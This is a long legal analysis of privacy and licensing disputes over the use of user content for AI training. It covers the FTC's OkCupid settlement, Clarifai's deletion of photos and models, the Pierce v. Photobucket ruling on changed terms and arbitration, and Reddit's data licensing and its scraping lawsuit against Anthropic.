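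The ban lasts twenty years and covers OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, but not Match's other sites. The companies must file one sworn compliance report after a year, give the order to relevant managers for ten years and keep records of privacy complaints. The order needed a judge's approval to take effect and was still awaiting it when ArentFox Schiff published its analysis.

Section 5 already prohibits every misrepresentation on that list. The order mainly adds monitoring and a more serious consequence for a second offence, which would also violate a court order. OkCupid must describe its practices accurately, but it does not have to get consent before sharing photos, run a privacy programme or tell the people in the photos what happened. Venable notes that many earlier FTC privacy orders included such duties. Gateway, for example, had to get opt-in consent before disclosing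 information it had already collected.

### Why OkCupid paid nothing

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. According to an FTC memo on its powers (2025), it can seek civil penalties from a company that violates an FTC order already binding it, knowingly breaks one of the agency's trade rules, or engages in a practice it knows the FTC has ruled unlawful in a contested case against someone else. A settlement does not count as such a ruling, so the Gateway and 1Health settlements could not expose anyone else to penalties.

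The FTC sued OkCupid under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to ask a court for an injunction. For many years the FTC also used this section to obtain money, but the Supreme Court ended that in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Courts can no longer use Section 13(b) to make companies refund consumers or give up their unjust gains, as Slaughter (2022) explained in *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Joined by Chair Lina M. Khan*.

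Section 19 of the Act still allows refunds, but the process is slower. The FTC must first obtain a final order in its own administrative process, then prove to a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. OkCupid's denials might have helped prove this. The loss would have been difficult to value, though, because Clarifai had paid nothing for the data and users had not been charged for the transfer.

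Match did agree to pay $14 million in another case in 2025, over its guarantees, its cancellation process and locked accounts, according to the FTC's *Match Group, Inc* case page. The FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) shows that the agency had also relied there on Section 19 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. The FTC had no comparable statute for a broken promise about photos.

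### Everalbum and the deletion of models

If a company deletes only the photos it should not have had, it keeps the model it trained on them and most of what it gained. Under model deletion, the company must also destroy the model and start again with data it is allowed to use.

The FTC used this remedy in January 2021 against Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app that has since closed. The agency accused it of deceiving users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete models and algorithms as well as data. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm, called this a powerful new tool and warned AI developers to check where their data came from.

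Everalbum had both collected the photos and built the models, so one order could cover both. In the OkCupid case the models belonged to Clarifai, which was not a party to the settlement and was not accused of wrongdoing by the FTC. Clarifai had made no promise to OkCupid's users, so a deception case against it would have been difficult. The FTC would probably have had to argue unfairness, which Ferguson reads narrowly.

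No order required Clarifai to delete anything, but on 7 April 2026, eight days after the settlement, it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, according to a document seen by Reuters. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also destroyed any models built with the photos and had never passed the data on to anyone else. It is not clear whether the FTC had asked for the certification.

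Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that nobody outside the company knows whether anything survives in models that Clarifai licensed to others or derived from the originals. The settlement gives the FTC no continuing right to check Clarifai's records. By then Clarifai had had more than eleven years to benefit from the photos, and a face-recognition model from 2014 or 2015 would probably have been worth little to it in 2026.

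### The argument over the outcome

Critics thought OkCupid's penalty was too light. Douglas Farrar, a former director of public affairs at the FTC, described it as "A promise not to do it again" in a post reproduced by Townhall, a conservative news site. After Clarifai reported the deletion, Trahan called it a step in the right direction but said that the FTC should never have settled for less. The FTC's spokesman, Joe Simonson, called the matter "a completely baseless issue manufactured by Democrats".

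When the FTC announced the settlement, its consumer-protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, said that the agency "enforces the privacy promises that companies make", even if it has to go to court for the documents. The FTC also accused Match and OkCupid of trying to obstruct its investigation. The Commission voted 2–0 to approve the case.

The criticism about money is the weaker one, because Congress and the Supreme Court had left the FTC unable to impose a fine. The FTC could still negotiate a payment, as it did with 1Health in 2023, two years after the *AMG* decision. But the limits on fines and refunds do not explain why the order leaves out a consent requirement, notice to the affected users or a duty on OkCupid to seek the photos' deletion. The FTC could have pressed for all of these, and Match had demanded deletion in 2019.

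Users have had little success on their own. They cannot sue under Section 5, and an Illinois lawsuit against Clarifai under that state's biometric-privacy law failed in 2021 because the court found it had no jurisdiction over the company. The National Law Review reported that Clarifai had made sales to only two customers in Illinois, for a total of seven cents.

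## Photobucket: new terms for people who had left

OkCupid gave an AI company its users' photos without changing its terms, but the photo-hosting site Photobucket changed its terms first. In 2024 it added a consent to AI training and emailed people who had not logged in for ten years or more. Four people sued, and on 10 March 2026 a federal judge in Colorado decided in *Pierce v. Photobucket* which of them had accepted the new terms.

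### Thirteen billion images and few users

Photobucket opened in 2003. According to the law firm Olshan's client alert *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*, the plaintiffs allege that the site had over 100 million registered users and more than 13 billion images at its peak. In 2017 it began charging far more for hosting than its competitors did. Most users stopped using the site, Eric Goldman writes in *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, but Photobucket kept their photos.

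By April 2024 only about 2 million people still used Photobucket, according to Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*. Ted Leonard, who ran the company with a staff of 40, told Reuters that he was in talks with several technology companies that wanted to license its 13 billion photos and videos to train models that generate new images. He had discussed prices of 5 cents to $1 per photo and more than $1 per video. Even at 5 cents an item, one licence for the whole archive would bring in $650 million.

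Most of this material came from people who had stopped using Photobucket and had agreed to terms written long before image generators existed. The company wanted them to accept newer terms so that it could sell the material with confidence.

### The emails

Photobucket started emailing its old users in May and June 2024, ahead of new terms and a new biometric policy that took effect on 22 July. Biometric information here means measurements of the body, such as the geometry of a face, that software can use to recognise someone. The emails asked people whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts, but every link, including the one for deletion, led to a page for accepting the new terms.

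According to a copy of the notice that a user posted on the technology site TechPowerUp, Photobucket would use biometric measurements "solely" to train AI systems and for later uses resulting from that training. Allowing those later uses removes most of the limit implied by "solely", since a company can derive a very wide range of products from a trained model.

Photobucket claimed the right to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" the biometric information of people who had done nothing by 5 September, 45 days after 22 July. According to the complaint, quoted in *Photobucket Facing Lawsuit Over Plan to Sell 13 Billion User Photos*, the company treated these users as having "implicitly consented" through "their silence". The plaintiffs also allege that people who refused the AI use would have their photos deleted. Users had the same 45 days to use a separate opt-out from the new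 arbitration clause.

The terms exempted residents of eleven states with privacy laws, including California, Illinois and Texas. But MediaPost's *Photobucket Hit With Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that the exemption applied only to residents who told Photobucket where they lived, by email or by updating their profiles. Someone who never opened the message had no way of knowing about this requirement, and so was unlikely to benefit from the exemption.

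Unlike Gateway and 1Health, Photobucket notified people. But it treated silence as agreement, which fell well short of the affirmative express consent that FTC staff had called for earlier that year.

In its motion to dismiss the case, Photobucket (2025) says that it has never licensed images for biometric analysis or for generating AI images and does not intend to, and it had filed declarations to that effect. According to the motion, the plaintiffs concede that they know of no licence it has signed. Leonard's talks in 2024 are consistent with this, since they could have ended without a signed licence. No buyer has come to light, but Biometric Update's *US courts training plaintiffs and defendants on repurposing biometric data* reports that Photobucket told at least one Illinois user that his data might already have been sold.

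### Why the plaintiffs cannot seek damages

Mac Pierce, Niki Hughes and Valerie Cumming had held Photobucket accounts. The fourth plaintiff, Sean Hughes, never had one, but Ms Hughes had uploaded photos of him. The four sued on behalf of a proposed class of users, mainly under state privacy and consumer laws. The most important of these laws was the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a written release before a company collects someone's face geometry and sets damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation.

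A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. Photobucket argued that the plaintiffs had no such injury because they were objecting to a plan it might never carry out. Judge Philip Brimmer partly agreed, holding that they had standing to seek equitable relief, meaning court orders such as an injunction, but not damages. This matches *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm can justify an injunction but does not by itself justify damages.

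This removed most of the money from the case. If Photobucket is telling the truth about its intentions, the plaintiffs can win little more than an order forbidding something it does not plan to do. The FTC, by contrast, does not need standing to bring a complaint in its own administrative process, so it could charge 1Health over new terms that nobody had yet used.

### Who accepted the 2024 terms

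Photobucket also wanted the dispute out of court. Its 2024 terms contained an arbitration clause that some earlier versions lacked, so the judge had to decide whether each plaintiff had accepted the 2024 terms.

Platforms usually change their terms through a "continued use" clause, which lets the company post new terms and treats later use of the service as acceptance. In contract law, the new terms are an offer, and using the service is the conduct that accepts it. This can work for people who still log in and know about the change, but it is hard to find any such conduct by people who have left.

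Photobucket's amendment clause had changed over the years, and so had its choice of which state's law governed the contract.

| Plaintiff | Terms accepted | Last use | How users would accept later changes | Must she or he arbitrate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Pierce | 2008 | 2014 | By "continued use" of the site | No |
| Valerie Cumming | 2013 | 2013 at the latest | By using the site after a change, even without separate notice | No |
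| Niki Hughes | 2006 | 2011 at the latest | By using the services; users "advised to periodically check" for changes | Yes, for most claims |
| Sean Hughes | None | Never had an account | Not applicable | No |

Brimmer held that a reasonable person who had not logged in for nearly ten years would not think that failing to remove old photos counted as "continued use". He rejected the idea that Pierce was still using Photobucket's storage because his pictures were on its servers in 2024.

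He reached the same result for Cumming. The parties disputed when she had opened her account and when she had last used it, but they agreed that the 2013 terms applied and that she had not used the site after that year. Her clause was tougher than Pierce's because it applied "regardless of any separate notice", but it still applied only if she had used the site after the change.

Mr Hughes had not accepted any terms, and the judge found that he was not a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone a contract is intended to benefit even though he did not sign it. His position matters beyond Photobucket because photo archives contain pictures of many people who never opened an account. A user can license the copyright in a picture she took of a friend, but it is hard to see how she could agree on the friend's behalf to let a company measure his face.

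The judge treated Ms Hughes differently. She had agreed to the 2006 terms "as they may be updated from time to time", and the company had advised her to check its website for changes. Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) explains that this gave her constructive notice, meaning that the law treats her as knowing that Photobucket could impose new terms. The judge concluded that she had a duty to keep up with them. Under the 2024 terms, failing to opt out within 45 days counted as acceptance, and she did not opt out.

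### The argument over Ms Hughes

Goldman called this holding "wild". He argues that the judge in effect expected a reasonably careful person to keep checking a website's terms 13 years after abandoning it, and cited no evidence that anyone does this. He also points out that Pierce's 2008 terms gave much the same advice, that it was "important that you review this Agreement regularly". The judge gave that sentence no weight in Pierce's case. Goldman found two other differences between the cases, but neither persuaded him. California law governed Ms Hughes' terms and Colorado law governed Pierce's, and Ms Hughes admitted receiving emails about the changes, although she had not paid attention to them.

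The wording of the 2006 terms supports Goldman. The judge read "advised to periodically check" as an obligation, but people are usually free to ignore advice. The sentence on updates also begins "By using the Services you agree". If leaving old photos on the site was not use in Pierce's case, it is hard to see how Ms Hughes was using the services in 2024.

The dates are also uncertain. Photobucket noted in its motion that, according to the complaint, Pierce and Ms Hughes had both joined in 2011, yet the judge applied the 2008 terms to him and the 2006 terms to her. If the same version had governed both accounts, the judge would have had little reason to treat them differently.

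The best defence of the holding starts with the fact that the company emailed Ms Hughes about the change and she received the message, so she did not have to visit an abandoned website to discover it. She had also agreed years earlier that the terms could change. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, accepts silence as agreement in a few situations, including where earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect a person to object. That might cover a customer who agreed in advance that terms could change, was told of a change and had 45 days to refuse it.

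That would be a respectable argument, but the judge made a slightly different one in the passages Goldman quotes. She relied on the user's duty to check the website, which would bind even someone who had received no email. The emails are also poor evidence that the user had a fair chance to refuse, if even the link for deleting an account led to a page for accepting the terms.

### How other courts treat changed terms

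The leading case against a duty to check for new terms is *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007). Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from a company whose business Talk America later acquired. Talk America posted a revised contract on its website with new charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions, and did not notify him. He kept using the service for four years. The Ninth Circuit held that the new terms did not bind him. It reasoned that a revised contract is only an offer, and a customer cannot accept an offer he doesn't know about. It also held that a customer does not have to keep checking a website for changes to his contract.

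Douglas, who won, was still a paying customer, unlike Ms Hughes, who had left by 2011 and lost. The advice in her 2006 terms and the emails she admitted receiving are the only real grounds for distinguishing the two cases.

Some judges have been more willing to enforce a company's reserved right to change its terms. In *Miracle-Pond v. Shutterfly* (2020), a federal court in Illinois sent a biometric-privacy claim against another photo company to arbitration. According to Carlton Fields' *Illinois Federal Court Finds Shutterfly User Must Arbitrate Illinois Biometric Privacy Claim*, the customer had agreed in 2014 that Shutterfly could change its terms at any time by posting them online. It posted new terms in May 2015, and she kept using its products. The ruling is the closest support for Brimmer's reasoning about the 2006 terms, since it also binds a customer to changes she had no separate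 notice of. But she was an active customer, and the court treated her continued use as acceptance.

A week before the Photobucket ruling, the Ninth Circuit made it easier to enforce changes to terms of service sent by email. In *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile*, a case against a maker of tracking devices, one plaintiff found the company's email in a spam folder months later and the other never saw it. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email* reports that the court held the email was enough to put both on inquiry notice, because they had registered email addresses as Tile users. According to the email, using the service after a certain date would mean agreement, and both plaintiffs had done so. The decision therefore helps a platform much more with its current users than with people who have left.

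District courts have been less willing to enforce changes sent by email. In July 2025 a federal court refused to enforce an arbitration clause that the supermarket chain Safeway had added to its rewards programme the year before. According to Mondaq's *Addition of Arbitration Provision to Terms Not Binding Without Consumers' Clear Agreement*, Safeway had emailed members a link to the new terms and given them 30 days from their next purchase to opt out.

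The Hughes holding is hardest to reconcile with *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific*, decided five months later (August 2026). An employer had emailed a worker four times about an arbitration agreement that he would accept by not opting out within 45 days. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, reports that the company's records did not show that he had viewed the emails. Applying California law, the Ninth Circuit found no agreement and wrote that "silence alone does not constitute assent". Ms Hughes' case also involved California law, a 45-day opt-out period and an inference of assent from silence, but had the opposite result.

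There are two reasons not to treat the conflict as complete. Ms Hughes admitted receiving her emails, whereas Rickes declared that he did not recall his, and Duane Morris' *You've Got Email* (2026) stresses the evidence that he never opened them. The *Rickes* decision is also unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent, and a Colorado court would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit anyway. Still, Ms Hughes would have a good argument on appeal.

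Davis Wright Tremaine's *Time to Rethink Amending Online Agreements* (2022) had warned companies that notice plus "continued use" might no longer be enough, and recommended a screen on which users click to accept the change. Goldman reluctantly reached the same view in *Amending Your TOS?*, after the dating app Bumble won a case by blocking its users until they clicked through. But a blocking screen only works on people who open the app. Goldman doubts that any method can bind every former user, and says he has no solution.

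As a result, most of Photobucket's archive probably remains under the terms that users accepted when they were active. The March ruling did not settle whether those terms allow AI training, which depends on the wording of each version's content licence.

### What the arbitration clause did

Arbitration replaces the judge and jury with a private decision-maker. Companies like it partly because they can combine it with a ban on class actions. Photobucket's terms of April 2026, for example, allowed arbitration "only on an individual basis". Few people will pay a lawyer to argue about one account's photos, so a clause like this often ends the dispute. It also keeps courts from deciding whether old users agreed to AI training, because they must first decide whether the case belongs in court or in arbitration.

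Photobucket's 2024 clause did not cover intellectual-property claims. The plaintiffs had included a claim under section 1202(b) of US copyright law, which forbids removing copyright management information, such as a photographer's name attached to a picture. The judge treated this as an intellectual-property claim and left it in court, even for Ms Hughes. Goldman warns companies that such exceptions have become dangerous, because plaintiffs can add a section 1202 claim to almost any dispute about training data. The claim may still fail. Photobucket argues that the plaintiffs have not identified any photo that carried such information.

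Three plaintiffs did not have to arbitrate, and the fourth had one claim that stayed in court, but Brimmer paused the entire case until the fourth plaintiff's arbitration finishes. His reasons, quoted in *In complex decision, Judge Brimmer administratively closes lawsuit v. Photobucket* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), were the "significant overlap" between the two sets of claims and the possibility that the arbitrator's findings would have a "preclusive effect", meaning that they would settle the same questions in court.

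This makes some sense for Ms Hughes, who would otherwise be fighting Photobucket in court and in arbitration at the same time. It is harder to justify for Pierce, Cumming and Mr Hughes, who won the argument about whether they had agreed to arbitrate but still have to wait for an arbitration they are not part of. Goldman could not see the reason, since the arbitrator's decision will not bind the court on their claims.

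The judge closed the case administratively, so either side can ask to reopen it for good cause. Law360's *Pierce et al v. Photobucket, Inc* page described the ruling as letting most of the suit move forward, but the whole suit is on hold for now. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Pierce v. Photobucket* page, as archived in July, listed nothing after the March decision.

If the case resumes, Photobucket can also argue that a company that only stores or licenses photos has not collected anyone's face geometry. The Illinois law excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers. On Photobucket's view, any AI company that measured the faces would be liable instead.

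### The promise of August 2026

Photobucket has since reversed its terms. Too Long Didn't Read, a site that compares versions of companies' policies, shows in *Biometric Information Privacy Policy* (2026) that by 13 April 2026 Photobucket's policy ruled out selling or profiting from users' content or biometric information. On 11 August Photobucket renamed the service Groupsy, and its new biometric policy also ruled out licensing. The new terms of use, which Too Long Didn't Read's *Terms of Use* (2026) compares with the old ones, include the sentence "Photobucket will never use your photos or videos to train artificial intelligence."

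A flat promise like this protects old users more than the lawsuit has so far. The FTC can hold a company to a public promise whether or not a particular user accepted the terms containing it. After Gateway, Photobucket would also take a serious legal risk if it quietly withdrew the promise and applied the change to photos it already had.

The August terms are worse for dormant accounts in other respects. Photobucket can now delete an old free account and its photos "without notice" if the owner doesn't move to a paid plan. Photos that were public before 6 February 2024 may also stay under the licence in force when their owners uploaded them.

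## Reddit: selling access to users' posts

Reddit, a discussion site, relied mostly on the terms it already had, whereas Photobucket wanted its old users to accept new ones before it sold their pictures. According to 404 Media, Reuters reported in February 2024, three months before Photobucket sent its first emails, that Google would pay Reddit $60 million a year to train AI models on users' posts. Reddit was about to go public, and in its filing for investors it called those posts "a valuable source of conversation data and knowledge".

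Reddit wrote hardly any of the posts it sells access to and doesn't own the rest. Its licensing business therefore depends on whether a platform can pass its users' permission on to a buyer, and whether permission given before generative AI covers training. It also depends on whether Reddit can stop AI companies from taking the posts without paying, because otherwise they would have little reason to buy access.

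### What Reddit sells

Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), filed under the same California law as X's, reproduces the user agreement in force from 16 September 2024. Users keep ownership of their posts and grant Reddit a licence much like X's, but broader. It is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so closing an account does not end it, and it is transferable, so a company that bought Reddit's business could take it over. Users also give up any claim to be named as the author and let Reddit remove the metadata attached to their posts. That would make it harder for them to bring the copyright claim that was allowed to proceed in the Photobucket case, which concerned the removal of such information.

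The most important part of the licence for sales is the right to make posts available to companies "who partner with Reddit", which lets Reddit offer a buyer both permission and access. Because the licence is non-exclusive, any user can also let an AI company train on her own posts. But no AI company could negotiate with each of Reddit's more than 100 million daily users, and only Reddit can supply billions of posts and comments from its own servers, including new ones as they arrive. A buyer that thought copyright law didn't require permission for training might still pay for the access.

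Dan Saltman, in *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI. How to Make It Stop*, estimates how much Reddit earns per post from licensing. He writes for Redact, which sells software for deleting old posts, so he has an interest in alarming Reddit's users, but his figures come mostly from Reddit's own accounts. Reddit's filing put its licensing contracts at $203 million, and OpenAI signed one in May 2024. In 2025, Reddit earned $140 million, about 6% of its revenue, in a category that is almost entirely licensing. Saltman divides that by the year's 4.3 billion posts and comments and gets about three cents each. The real price per item is lower, since buyers also want the older posts, which go back nearly two decades.

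Reddit gives users no setting to keep their public posts out of these deals. The deals exclude private messages, private communities and deleted posts. According to Saltman, Reddit says its contracts require buyers to stop using a post once its author deletes it, and that it notifies buyers of deletions as they happen. Deleting a post does not change models that have already trained on it.

### The FTC's inquiry

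On 14 March 2024, a month after FTC staff warned about quiet changes to terms, Reddit received a letter from the agency, whose staff had opened a non-public inquiry into the "sale, licensing, or sharing of user-generated content" for AI training. Reddit disclosed the letter the next day in an amended share filing, quoted in RightsTech's *Will the Price Be Right for AI Training Rights?* (2024). It expected the agency to ask for a meeting and documents, according to Axios' *FTC launches inquiry into Reddit's AI deals, ahead of IPO* (2024). The company told investors that it was not surprised by the agency's interest, given how new such deals were. It did not believe it had engaged in "any unfair or deceptive trade practice", as Reuters' *Reddit receives FTC inquiry on AI-related deals ahead of IPO* (2024) reports.

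Such an inquiry is a request for information and does not mean the FTC thinks a company has broken the law. On the public facts, a case against Reddit would be harder to make than one against OkCupid. Reddit's licence openly allowed it to pass posts to partners, whereas OkCupid had listed the kinds of company that could receive users' data, and Clarifai did not fit any of them.

Reddit made its first reported sale for AI training before its licence named that use. The licence in the user agreement in Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* for the last quarter of 2023 does not mention AI. The September 2024 version is otherwise identical, but adds that the licence includes, "for example", the right to train AI and machine-learning models on users' content. But Reddit did tell users about a revised agreement at about the time the deal became public, according to The Stack.

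As with X, this resembles the retroactive amendment that FTC staff warned about only if the older wording did not already cover training. In that case, Reddit had sold something it had no right to sell, and its new sentence could not fix that for old posts without users' agreement.

### Can a platform pass its users' permission on?

In *Agence France-Presse v. Morel*, the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) argued that Twitter's terms gave it a licence to use a photographer's pictures, although it had no deal with Twitter. Daniel Morel, a freelance photographer, was in Haiti during the earthquake of January 2010 and posted his pictures through TwitPic, a photo service linked to Twitter. Another user copied them and posted them as his own. AFP took the pictures from that user's page and distributed them to its subscribers.

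AFP argued that Twitter's terms allowed it to use Morel's pictures. It claimed to be a third-party beneficiary of the licence, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In an earlier ruling in the case, the court had interpreted the terms as licensing only Twitter and its partners, National Law Review reports. On 14 January 2013 Judge Alison Nathan agreed that AFP had no licence and held that AFP and the Washington Post had infringed Morel's copyright, as Lawrence and Kitano (2013) explain in *Thinking About Using Pictures Pulled From Twitter?*.

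Nathan relied partly on Twitter's assurance to users that "what's yours is yours". Techdirt's *Court, Once Again, Explains To AFP That Twitter's Terms Don't Give It The Right To Use Any Photo* (2013) quotes her reasoning that the assurance would be meaningless if outsiders could take pictures off Twitter and license them without the owner's consent.

Unlike AFP, Google has a contract with the platform, and the licence users grant Reddit expressly covers its partners. The AFP ruling helps Reddit sell access to posts, because an AI company without a deal can't claim that Reddit's terms license it to use them.

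But Reddit cannot sell rights that its users never had. The user who copied Morel's pictures had no rights in them to give Twitter or anyone else, and the same is true of Reddit users who paste other people's news articles, photographs or song lyrics into threads. Reddit's agreement makes users promise that they hold the necessary rights. That lets Reddit blame the user if the promise is false, but it does not give Google permission from the real owner.

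In *Sinclair v. Ziff Davis*, the professional photographer Stephanie Sinclair sued after the news site Mashable embedded a picture from her public Instagram account in an article about female photographers, using a tool that Instagram offered to publishers. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed her claim in April 2020. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Sinclair v. Ziff Davis, LLC* (2020), the judge reasoned that Sinclair had accepted Instagram's terms, which let Instagram grant sublicences, and that Mashable had one.

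Two months later Wood reopened the case against Mashable. In her June 2020 order, *Sinclair v. Ziff Davis, LLC*, she still held that Sinclair had authorised Instagram to sublicense her public posts. But the court papers did not show that Instagram had granted Mashable a sublicence. Mashable relied on a statement in Instagram's policy for developers that its tools help publishers "get digital rights to media". Wood now thought this statement could be read in more than one way, and a licence must convey the owner's "explicit consent". Three weeks earlier, another Manhattan judge had found the same policy unclear in a case against Newsweek.

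For a sublicence to be valid, therefore, the user must give the platform the power to sublicense, and the platform must then clearly grant a licence to the third party. Reddit's user agreement expressly gives Reddit that power. Reddit's grant to Google should be easier to prove than Instagram's to Mashable, because a company paying $60 million a year can insist that its contract say exactly what it may do. Sublicensing is probably the strongest part of Reddit's legal position.

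### Does an old licence cover training?

A sublicence can't be wider than the licence it comes from, so the deals also depend on what users permitted when they posted. American courts have dealt with similar disputes whenever a new technology has created a new market for old works, and they have not settled on one approach.

In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures* (1988), the owner of a song had licensed it in 1969 for use in the film *Medium Cool*, including showings on television. Paramount later sold the film on videocassette. The Ninth Circuit held that the licence did not cover videocassettes, because home video recorders were unknown in 1969 and the licence reserved to the owner every right it did not grant. The judges also read the contract in light of copyright law's purpose, which they took to be protecting authors.

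The Second Circuit was more generous to the licence holder in *Boosey & Hawkes v. Walt Disney* (1998). Igor Stravinsky had given Disney permission in 1939 to use *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia* and to record it "in any manner, medium or form". Disney released the film on video in 1991, and the publisher that held Stravinsky's rights sued. The court looked for the most reasonable reading of the words, without favouring authors or licence holders, and held that anyone who wants an exception to their ordinary meaning has to negotiate for it. It also noted that a small market for watching films at home already existed in 1939.

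Under the *Boosey* approach, Reddit would probably win. Its 2023 licence allowed it to "use, copy, modify, adapt" posts and prepare derivative works from them. Unlike X's 2023 terms, the licence did not list the purposes for which Reddit could do this. Training involves copying, and it is hard to argue that training isn't a "use".

The licence's other broad phrase, "now known or later developed", is open to the same objection as X's, because it modifies "media formats and channels". Proskauer (2025) warns companies that a court may apply such a phrase only to the words next to it. A reader of a 2015 comment might expect the phrase to allow the comment's use in a podcast or a phone app, but probably not in a chatbot's training data.

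Users could also respond that the *Boosey* rule assumes the parties could negotiate. Stravinsky could have asked Disney to limit the licence, but someone opening a Reddit account must accept the agreement as written, and courts usually read ambiguous language in a standard-form contract against the company that wrote it. The venue also favours users, because Reddit's agreement sends disputes to courts in San Francisco, where federal judges must follow the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Cohen*.

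That advantage is smaller than it sounds. The *Cohen* judges were interpreting a narrow licence, and Reddit's is not. They distinguished an earlier case about the film *American Graffiti*, where the licence extended to "any means or methods now or hereafter known" and therefore covered videocassettes. The users' strongest argument is that nobody could have had generative AI in mind, but a court that started from the wording might not consider it.

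The dispute between Fastcase, a legal research company, and Alexi, an AI start-up, may show how judges handle the point. Their 2021 data licence, signed the year before ChatGPT appeared, limited Alexi to "internal research purposes". Fastcase alleges that Alexi trained a commercial product on the data, and Alexi replies that the agreement was never meant to rule this out. In December 2025 the court refused Alexi an emergency order restoring its access, but did not decide what the licence covered. Reddit's users could learn little from even a clear win for Fastcase, because the licence they grant Reddit has no research limit and no ban on commercial use.

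Reddit's archive also goes back well before 2023, and people posted under whatever terms applied at the time. Under the agreement, users grant the licence "when Your Content is created with or submitted to the Services", which suggests that new wording applies to new posts. Reddit could instead rely on its clause treating continued use as acceptance of revised terms, but the Photobucket ruling showed that this argument is much weaker against people who have left.

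### Can Reddit stop others from training on the same posts?

Reddit's user agreement, like X's, forbids scraping without the platform's written consent. A platform that sues over a breach of such a ban relies on state contract or tort law (torts are civil wrongs such as trespass). Federal copyright law may then pre-empt, or override, its claims.

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress wanted one copyright system for the whole country, so section 301 of the Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright in the kinds of work that copyright covers. If a platform's complaint amounts to unauthorised copying of posts, it is a copyright claim, whatever the platform calls it, and it belongs to the people who wrote the posts. A state-law claim survives only if it requires an extra element that copyright infringement does not, such as damage to the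 platform's computers. Courts also apply a looser test, conflict pre-emption, which blocks state-law claims that would obstruct Congress's aims.

In May 2024, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California applied the looser test against X in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. Bright Data collects and sells public data from websites, including posts that X also sells access to, and sells tools that let customers do their own scraping. Alsup accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data, which knew what they were, but he dismissed the claims about copying and selling posts.

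X's difficulty was its own licence. A non-exclusive licence holder may use a work but has "no legal right to exclude others" from it, and the scraping ban would have given X that right over hundreds of millions of people's posts. Alsup found that this conflicted with copyright law in three ways:

- It would take away the authors' own choice about who may copy their work.
- It would let X charge for copying that the law allows without permission as fair use.
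- It would give X control over material that copyright doesn't protect at all, such as likes, user names and very short comments.

X could have avoided the first problem by taking ownership of users' posts or an exclusive licence to them. Alsup, who wrote that X "wants it both ways", explained that platforms don't do this because it would put at risk their legal protection from liability for what users publish.

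He left room for claims that serve another purpose, such as protecting users' privacy, but did not believe this was X's purpose, because X was willing to let others copy its users' posts "so long as it gets paid".

X tried again with more detail about its servers, alleging that scrapers make up only 3% to 5% of its traffic but as much as 99% of requests to some parts of the site, and that coping with them costs over $100 million a year. In a second *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* order in November, Alsup (2024) allowed the claims about access to go ahead, including one for the fees that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid X. The claims about copying and selling still failed. Alsup compared X to a historian who gathers facts and other people's quotations into a manuscript. The historian may have a case against someone who breaks in to read it, but not against someone who only reuses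 the facts and quotations.

Reddit's case against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, went better for the platform. Reddit sued in a San Francisco state court on 4 June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its site to train Claude. It brought five claims under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to its computers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. It did not sue for copyright infringement, which would have been difficult because the posts belong to its users.

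Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, which only federal courts can hear. It called Reddit's state-law headings "mere labels", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) reports that she found every claim had an element beyond those of a copyright claim.

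Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) goes through Reddit's claims. Thompson accepted that Reddit's posts are the kind of work copyright covers. But the user agreement also restricts how people may access the site and protects its technical systems, which copyright law does not do. The unjust enrichment and trespass claims rested on allegations that Anthropic got past technical safeguards. The interference claim relied on Reddit's promises to protect users' privacy. Reddit also alleged that Anthropic publicly claimed to obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website wants automated visitors to avoid, but ignored Reddit's.

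The rulings are closer than the results suggest. Many of the facts that persuaded Thompson concern how Anthropic gained access to Reddit, and Alsup also let X sue over access once it had described the harm to its servers. The judges disagree mainly over contracts. Alsup would not enforce a standard-form ban on copying and selling public posts, whereas Thompson thought that Reddit's ban on scraping for commercial use created duties that copyright law does not.

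They also treated privacy differently. Anthropic could repeat Alsup's remark about being paid, since Reddit sells the same posts to Google and OpenAI. Reddit would answer that those buyers, unlike scrapers, have to honour deletions. X made much the same argument in its second attempt, but Alsup rejected it because X was not asking for anything that would protect its users' privacy.

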